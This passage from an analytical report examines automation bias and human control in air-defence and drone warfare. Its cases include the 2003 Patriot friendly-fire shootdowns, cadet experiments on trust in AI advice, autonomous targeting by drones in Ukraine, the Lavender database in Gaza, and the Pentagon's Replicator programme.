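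The Army came home very confident in the automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

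This looks like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, except that crews didn't have to break a rule because the Army changed it after a single short war. That war was weak evidence that the automatic mode was safe around friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Early in the invasion, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait descended rapidly from 23,000 feet. A Patriot battery near the border classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew saw a symbol on the screen coming straight at them and fired, killing both airmen.

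FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, though it seemed to the crew to be working normally. Without a friendly reply, the computer relied on the jet's flight path. The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. A jet descending fast enough could meet those criteria.

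The operators were newly trained, and vital parts of their communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf, according to FlightGlobal. British accounts therefore describe the battery as "autonomous", apparently in the sense that it was cut off from other units, not that it was firing automatically. With better links, someone elsewhere might have told the crew that a friendly jet was returning.

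It's hard to say how long the crew had to decide. The Cove puts three minutes between the classification and the hit, including the missile's flight. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the missile hit the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time" away. The Tornado would have had to fly at 960 miles per hour to cover that distance in a minute, so two minutes is more likely. The crew could have waited a little longer, but they thought a missile was about to hit them.

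US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found that those rules were among the contributory factors, along with Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and crew training, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary*. Defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working identification. The two findings are compatible because the crew could have correctly followed inadequate rules.

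### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before a battery fired. They kept the automatic mode but added a manual step, which led to the next shootdown, as Hawley describes.

1. Batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.
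2. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. Near the expected meeting point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but there was a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it.

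The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Hawley believes that the launch crew never knew for certain that they had hit a jet.

The standby rule gave a person final control over the launcher but not over what it fired at. The tactical director either didn't know that his order would make the system fire or forgot under pressure. The Pentagon's directive now requires clear controls to prevent this kind of confusion.

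An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director because he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to believe that the system was reliable.

Accounts differ on whether a person approved the shot at the Tornado. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification. Hawley writes that the battery that fired at the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, so the semi-automatic incidents may include the Tornado. But he also writes that the standby rule let batteries "remain" in automatic, which suggests they were using that mode before the rule. If an operator approved the shot, he relied on the same wrong classification that the automatic mode would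 have used.

In another incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar because he believed it belonged to an enemy missile battery, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. No deaths were reported. The pilot made much the same mistake as the Tornado's attackers, taking a friendly system for a threat and firing first, but no computer chose his target.

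### Two errors in 2.5 million

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded and one probably did, and none of the missiles did any damage.

The Board also explained why an accurate system could still shoot down friends. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries. If each aircraft passed every battery once per flight, that would be

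41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million

chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The Board put the number "in the millions". Two shootdowns in 2.46 million chances is one error in about 1.2 million, which would be an excellent result in almost any test.

Even with an error rate of one in a million, Patriot would be expected to shoot down about 2.5 friendly aircraft in such a war. For a 95 per cent chance of shooting down none, the error rate would have to be below about one in 48 million. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 144 million trials without an error. These numbers are rough, because many aircraft never came near most batteries, and a jet with broken friend-or-foe equipment is at risk from every battery it passes. Even so, the number of trials needed is so large that the Army couldn't rely on testing alone. The Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft,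 which reduce the number of risky encounters even if the software doesn't improve.

The crews needed to know how often the system was right when it reported a missile. Patriot fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its 11 targets were friendly. If it had fired at 90 missiles and made the same two mistakes, only about 2 per cent would have been friendly. A missile report from the same software, with the same error rate, therefore deserves much more trust during a heavy missile attack than when there are many friendly jets and few missiles.

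The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

The Board also found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Encrypted identification had also failed before the Black Hawk shootdown. Communication between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes was weak too, so a battery could be "very much alone".

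### Training crews to trust

After the war Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's discouraging answer is that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and when it fails they need time to understand what is happening. They also lose the skills they would need to take over.

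Hawley argues that more automation requires more training because operators have to know how the software produces its results and when it is likely to be wrong. The Army's training instead concentrated on qualifying soldiers to join a crew, and its own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

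Hawley had predicted trouble and had an obvious interest in showing he was right. But the Board independently criticised the automatic protocol and the training to trust it, and an officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight before a battery fires, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach operators to question a classification. But by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and soldiers still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred when the Army tested new software, especially if the test departed from its script.

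### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. A person may follow a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested these tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea and, in cities only, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and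 whether the advice was correct.

People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while people with a little knowledge trusted it too much. Those with more knowledge judged it more accurately. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on a new weapon could leave them overconfident.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In a model limited to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for skill and background, the figures were about 8 and 18 per cent.

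Cadets also paid more attention to testing than the younger, university-educated public, who hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets did no better on algorithm aversion, with both groups rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce only about 1,560 trials with any AI advice, and the researchers count 1,592. They therefore seem to have wrongly counted as averse to algorithms some people who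 were right the first time, received AI advice that matched their answer and kept it.

The result on wrong advice is more useful, though it doesn't show that training caused the difference. In practice rounds cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but cadets also differ from the public in ways it couldn't measure. The cadet experiment did measure decisions, unlike earlier surveys of attitudes by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use it.

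Taking a twelve-minute survey is very different from working at a Patriot control station. The cadets could compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft, while the battery that shot down the Tornado had little besides its own radar data. The advice the cadets received was also often wrong. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in the cadet study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Patriot's good record may therefore have made its crews less likely to notice when the system was wrong.

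Nobody ordered the cadets to trust the AI, but Kahn and colleagues accept that an army can cause the same errors by telling its people to trust a system more than it deserves. The Army did something close to this with Patriot, and choosing less gullible operators would not have fixed the problem.

### Two services, two kinds of mistake

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared Patriot with Aegis and found that the Army and Navy gave people different roles in similar systems. The Army encouraged Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a target, even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and told them to keep learning.

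They conclude that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on the human, and that either approach can fail. Their Navy example is *Vincennes*, where the crew overrode good data. They overstate slightly when they say that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. The computers had the right data, but sailors had to work out what it meant.

The 1991 manual is weaker evidence than it seems. It appeared three years after *Vincennes*, so its warnings may be a response to that disaster. It also required crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct friend-or-foe reply. A sailor could distrust the machine, as the manual advised, and still shoot down a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

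That fairly describes the danger on *Gettysburg* in 2024, where human control didn't make up for faulty identification equipment. The comparison explains why the Army's errors in 2003 and the Navy's in 1988 took different forms, but nobody has shown which service makes fewer errors. That would require counting the friendly aircraft each system encountered in similar conditions.

The Navy hasn't always designed its systems around their operators, either. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) quotes the Navy's review, which criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators used to older equipment. Ding argues that the way the military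 buys and develops software contributed to this accident and to the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns.

Hawley also complains that the Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves through design, testing and use in sequence. By the time soldiers discover how a system behaves in the field, changing it is difficult. The military can tell them to be careful through better doctrine, but they still have to work with the displays and modes the designers gave them.

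### Seconds to act

For about twenty years before Hawley wrote, automated air defences had to be under "positive human control". He says that nobody clearly defined this requirement and that it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

This could affect other autonomous weapons. Supervised air defences are widespread, and if armies treat an operator's presence as enough human control, that may become the accepted standard. A government that wants a new autonomous weapon could then say the weapon meets the standard, without having to defend the standard itself. The standard would have developed through the daily use of air defences, without needing a parliament's approval or a treaty.

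The usual reply is that air defences protect people from weapons already on their way, and that their crews may have only seconds to respond. Hawley largely accepts this for ballistic missiles. He writes that operators who insist on checking too much could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. For similar reasons, the Pentagon's directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

Too much human control can also be dangerous. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so the restriction was never tested against a missile attack.

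The shortage of time can't justify everything that went wrong in 2003. The Army had years to narrow the criteria that made a Tornado look like a missile, and the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was reacting to a missile that didn't exist. The need for speed is a good reason to let a computer fire at a ballistic missile, but a much weaker reason to accept poorly trained supervisors or to use the same automatic settings when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

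The hardest case is an attack by missiles and aircraft together, which the Defense Science Board expected in future wars. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members survived. Central Command's first statement did not name the weapon or explain the mistake, so the incident can't be attributed to Patriot or its automatic mode. But an air defence crew facing such an attack has to react to the missiles within seconds and still take the time to recognise its own side's jets.

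## Target selection under wartime pressure in Ukraine and Gaza

A Patriot crew can stop its system from firing, though it may have only seconds to do so. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their drones before impact, so engineers on both sides have built drones that can finish the attack without a pilot. In Gaza, Israeli analysts could intervene in every targeting decision, but officers have said that software suggested more targets than anyone could properly check. Most of the evidence from both wars comes from manufacturers, the warring sides and anonymous officers, so few of the claims below have independent confirmation.

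### How jamming cuts the link

A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft with a camera and usually an explosive charge. The pilot watches its video and steers it by radio. A jammer transmits powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the drone loses the pilot's commands or the pilot loses the picture. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and American and Ukrainian manufacturers. It reports that Russia uses portable jammers with a range of about 200 or 300 metres to protect valuable vehicles, and larger ones to disrupt whole areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes block Ukraine's own drones too.

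A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If the link fails during that time, the pilot cannot correct for wind or follow a moving target. Hills and buildings can block the signal even when the enemy is not jamming it. Even a working link may deliver the video two or three seconds late, and in that time a lorry at 60 kilometres per hour moves between 33 and 50 metres.

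Armies can also beat jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone receives its pilot's commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind it. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Russian and Ukrainian armies turned to these drones because they had trouble getting onboard guidance to work. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable's weight reduces payload and endurance, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

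### Holding, finding and choosing a target

The simplest onboard guidance holds a lock on a target that the pilot has chosen. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and switches on the lock. The software then steers the drone to the selected point, and the pilot can still make small corrections if the link works. A Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law makes a module with a similar function for about $50 to $100.

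Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that at first cost about $300, has a cruder targeting function, which follows a moving patch that stands out from the background without identifying the object. CSIS reports that every mass-produced Molniya now has this function and that Russia launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025.

A drone can lose its lock on a target if smoke or trees hide the target, or if the software confuses it with something nearby. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. To find a lost target again, the software needs a stored image of it or information on roughly what such a vehicle looks like. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a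 Business Insider report, cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, as saying in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones can keep finding and attacking a target after the operator loses control. But a drone that looks for a lorry like the one it lost may find a different lorry, so the search already involves some choice of target.

In the last stage, a person gives the drone an area and the software decides what to attack there. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, is working towards this stage. Its software already recognises infantry, tanks, lorries, civilian cars and minivans, and can lock on from a kilometre away. In June 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote that cameras that find a target and keep it in view were no longer unusual. Software that chooses the target and decides to attack was still in early combat testing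 on both sides, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*.

The best-known success rates come from the March 2025 study.

| What guides the last approach | Claimed success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, most missions | 10–15% | Interviews with drone operators |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | Interviews with drone operators |
| Software holding a lock | 70–80% | Interviews with military organisations and companies |
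| Software finding a lost target | No separate figure | |
| Software choosing a target | No figure | |

Nobody seems to have measured the 70 to 80 per cent success rate in a controlled test, and some of the people who vouched for it sell the software. CSIS also says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but an increase from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent would be between 3.5 and 8 times. For a skilled pilot, the gain would be less than threefold. It is also unclear whether the higher figure covers every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on. If half were lost before locking on, a 75 per cent success rate among the rest would mean fewer than 40 hits per 100 launches.

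In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years gave a less favourable assessment, calling the technology "raw". He said the drones had trouble following moving targets and that cheap cameras couldn't recognise anything at 500 metres, half the distance ZIR claims. The companies may use different cameras, but the gap is a good reason not to apply one firm's figures to another's drones.

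A success rate from one month may also not hold for the next version of the software, because Ukrainian engineers often retrain it to keep up with new decoys and camouflage. CSIS counts it as an advantage that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in as little as 30 minutes. That may be enough time to learn to switch on a target lock, but Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that learning when to distrust it takes much longer.

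Drones with AI guidance were still a small part of the war by the middle of 2025. Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, roughly 0.5 per cent of its drones. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

### Ukraine's rule on human control

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The article also says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for using autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the prohibition is in ministry rules that nobody has developed into a wider policy. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon,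 which makes it hard to say exactly what the ministry prohibits.

Most of what units report seems to fit the rule. Zhluktenko said every system then on the battlefield was under human control to a considerable extent. An operator usually chooses the target, and the software takes over when the signal fails. Because the operator cannot verify the target after losing the signal, the rule can allow this only if verification happens before the software locks on. On that reading, the ministry has accepted that the last human check may come a kilometre from the target, or about 36 seconds before impact at 100 kilometres per hour.

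One reported attack would clearly break the rule. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no video and no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew over the area and found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a lorry. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence so far that soldiers have died in such an attack. The attack may have happened before the ministry adopted its rules, which UNITED24 Media describes as "current", or somebody may have authorised an exception.

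Officials have also promoted weapons that could go further than the rule allows. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, announced a "mothership" drone that could use two smaller drones to find, identify and strike targets on its own up to 300 kilometres away. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone was. Beskrestnov's remark about combat testing is harder to reconcile with the ban, because he advises the ministry that issued it. An operator may stay ready to intervene during the tests, but if not, the ministry is letting units test in combat what its own rules forbid.

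### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at military airfields. The raid is well established, but the figure of 41 aircraft hit is Ukraine's own.

Accounts of the guidance differ slightly. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their course and prioritise targets if they lost the signal. Ukraine said that some drones did lose the signal and then followed a planned route, and that their warheads detonated automatically when they detected their targets. So software may have selected the aircraft that some of the drones hit.

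Even so, the raid would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions. The aircraft parked on a particular airfield are a specific group, and they stay in place, unlike a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. Parked bombers also have distinctive shapes and few civilians around them. Few settings would be easier for software controlling the last few seconds of an attack, so the raid is weak evidence about how the same technology would perform in a town.

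### The V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that routinely chooses its own targets. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). According to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground, using a small commercial computer from the American company Nvidia.

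Wreckage supports part of this description. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, but those from October and November had no communications equipment. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Without communications equipment, nobody could have been steering those drones, but they may still have been flying to coordinates that a person picked, as a cruise missile can. The software is better evidence that they chose their own targets, because the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for recognising objects in images.

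The most alarming report is also one of the least certain. In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones selected targets by themselves and acted as a group. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been able to redirect the seven. Calibre Defence reports that Ukrainian intelligence has also indicated that a pilot can fly the V2U manually. The idea that the drones recognise each other by coloured markings on their wings is inferred from photographs and the drones' behaviour, and CSIS says nobody can confirm it.

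The evidence is firmer for a strike in July 2026 that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian investigators said operators sent a small Russian drone towards the station and its software then picked a target there, most likely the propane tanks. They found no antennas on drones recovered in the region. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the wreckage contained an Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition code. These findings come from one side in the war, but outside experts could check them if they had the code.

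However, the strike may not have been an unintended engagement. If the operators wanted to blow up a petrol station, the drone did what they sent it to do. Software that recognised propane tanks perfectly could have killed the same three people, and so could a pilot with a good radio link. Autonomy made the drone harder to stop by jamming, but humans seem to have decided to attack a place where civilians buy fuel.

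### Whether better guidance spares bystanders

Developers argue that drones with onboard guidance can be more precise in combat than drones flown by a remote pilot. If so, they might also harm fewer bystanders, because a remotely piloted drone that loses its connection can crash into a house next to the target.

To hit 100 vehicles at the claimed 15 per cent success rate, an army has to launch about 667 drones, of which 567 fail. At the claimed 75 per cent rate, it needs about 133, of which 33 fail. Many failed drones endanger no one because they come down in fields or never explode, but fewer stray explosives should still mean fewer accidents if the army attacks the same number of targets.

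This argument has several gaps. The rates count hits on targets, and none comes with a count of dead or injured civilians. A hit may also be inexact, since CSIS says that guided drones are expected to land within a "reasonable radius". If a child ran into the road, a drone that had lost its link would carry on, even though a pilot with a working link could have turned it away. And because each hit now takes fewer drones, an army may attack targets that it would once have considered a waste.

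The argument works best for a drone that holds its lock on a tank in open country. It doesn't apply to software that chooses between vehicles, because recognising an object is different from identifying who is using it. Calibre Defence notes that armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy for the V2U to recognise because they look so distinctive. But both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian vehicles, and a drone would have to detect men in uniform getting into one to identify it as military. ZIR's software can recognise a minivan, but it could do so correctly every time without determining whether the passengers were soldiers or a family.

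### Lavender and the twenty-second check

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) describes Lavender and Gospel as two of the AI tools in the Israeli military's targeting process. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and humans decide whether to attack. Neither tool is a weapon, so an American weapon reviewer would have no drone or missile to classify. Just Security warns that definitions built around the weapon may miss autonomy elsewhere in the process.

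In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing sources in Israeli intelligence, described how officers had used the Lavender database. According to the AI Incident Database, The Guardian had access to the accounts and reported that Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets.

The sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had marked someone or examine the intelligence behind it. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly knew that the system erred in about 10 per cent of cases. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the investigation, some of the people Lavender marked had only a loose connection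 to militant groups, or none.

If the software wrongly marked a tenth of 37,000 people, that would be 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The reported check only confirmed that a target was male, so it would not catch any man the software had wrongly marked.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people the army had confirmed it could attack. According to the statement, as quoted by The Conversation, the military's directives require analysts to conduct "independent examinations"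 to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The military also said it assesses the expected civilian harm from each strike.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute with public information. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a defence research institute in London, concludes that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but says nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems. The sources are anonymous and may describe the habits of particular units. The military's statement describes what analysts have to do, which is weak evidence of what they did.

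### Lost links and long lists

In Ukraine, the operator may be willing to check the target but unable to communicate with the drone. A better link solves that problem, and a fibre-optic cable sometimes provides one. In Gaza, the analysts needed more time to check each name, which a better link would not have given them.

An intelligence officer told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Whether that was true depends on how many analysts the army was prepared to use. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took an hour, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 46 days. That delay would be serious in a war, but an army could choose to accept it. Adding pilots, however, would not make it possible to steer a drone that has stopped receiving signals.

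The effect on the written rules also appears to have differed. Ukraine's rule already allowed most of what Ukrainian units describe, if choosing a target before the weapon locks on counts as verification. The attack near Bakhmut departed from the rule if it happened as described and the rule was in force at the time.

It is hard to find a rule that the V2U's Russian users could have broken. According to CSIS, a draft AI law that the Russian government published in March 2026 explicitly exempts defence and security. The draft would therefore not prohibit Russian engineers from removing the drone's modem, which makes it impossible to call the drone back.

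In Israel, the press account mainly describes a change in the rules. Earlier, the military had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the person was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024). If commanders then approved whole lists, they permitted the 20-second check, and practical drift among junior officers would not explain it. If the military is right that its directives always required an independent examination, officers who checked only that the target was a man broke them. It is also possible that a commander counted 20 seconds as an examination without changing the directive, because the sentence the military quoted doesn't set a minimum time or specify which intelligence an analyst must read.

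The Israeli military could clear up much of the uncertainty about whether analysts were actually checking Lavender's work by publishing how long they spent on each name and how many names they rejected. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, analysts who were checking should have rejected about one name in ten.

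## Replicator: thousands of drones on a two-year deadline

On 28 August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a US programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She was in a hurry because of China, but the United States was not fighting a major war. Russia, Ukraine and Israel had all adopted new ways of selecting targets during wars. Replicator is therefore a better test than the older cases of whether rivalry alone leads armed forces to take shortcuts.

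*Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) reports Hicks's argument that the United States could not rely only on human-operated weapons to win a war with China, which has more ships, missiles and troops. She wanted "attritable" systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that an enemy loses money each time it has to fire a missile that costs more than the drone it destroys.

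Within days of the announcement, Chinese state television broadcast a segment about Replicator that included a hologram of Hicks. The announcement was meant to deter China, but it could also give China a reason to move faster.

### A deadline before a list of weapons

Hicks set the deadline before anyone had chosen the systems. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), which she wrote with her former speechwriter, says she kept the plan within a small group until the announcement because she expected other officials to delay or weaken it.

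Pentagon officials usually take one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose a system that provides it. Replicator's officials did this in about three months by working on several steps at once. Hicks denied that this was concurrency, the practice of building a weapon before its design is finished. She gave the example of a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service confirming a requirement on one secure call instead of passing a memo around for weeks, which saves time without removing any tests.

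But Hicks and Sherman also count the testing community among the many offices that affect how fast a programme moves. They complain that a programme needs approval from multiple offices, any one of which could stop it, and they wanted all of them to get to "yes" sooner. Pressing for faster approval is sensible when an office objects to paperwork, but it is risky when a tester has found a fault.

Their favourite precedent is the MRAP, an armoured truck that Defense Secretary Robert Gates bought by the thousand to protect troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon produced, tested and fielded the trucks at the same time, and casualties were about 75 per cent lower in them than in Humvees. Urgency made soldiers safer in that case. But the GAO noted that the programme used only proven technology, and Hicks and Sherman accept that this makes it different from Replicator.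 Replicator needed software that could coordinate many different drones, which nobody had proven at that scale.

The programme was to cost about $1 billion over two years. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. A July 2025 law included $500 million apparently meant for Replicator, but by then the deadline was less than two months away.

### Hundreds by the summer of 2025

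The programme had delivered "hundreds" of drones and had thousands more on contract when T.S. Allen, the Army officer who directed the drone effort, left in about June 2025. Allen gave this figure, the best one public, at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Nobody seems to have published a count for the end of August. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write that they can't say whether manufacturers met the goal.

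The programme may have missed its target for several reasons besides caution. High winds and wildfires in California interrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes one of the chosen munitions. The Washington Times (2025) blames turf wars and infighting for some of the slow progress. According to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours military restraint, the Wall Street Journal found that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make. Some were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them.

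Aditi Kumar, who helped run the programme from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, said it had deliberately bet on some unproven systems because new companies can't build factories without a first order. This is a good argument for buying prototypes, but it fits badly with a promise to field thousands of working systems in two years.

### Which weapons needed approval

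The public record doesn't show how Replicator dealt with the directive. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported in November 2023 that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon under the directive. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed compliance with it as an open issue. Hicks and Sherman never mention the directive in their history, although Hicks had approved its new version seven months before she announced Replicator.

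It is still possible to guess from the systems that officials or the press have named. The guesses in the last column apply the directive's definitions and do not come from the Pentagon.

| System | What it is | Would it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition | Not if it is built only to attack targets an operator selects |
| Altius-600 | Loitering munition | The same, though it may be capable of more |
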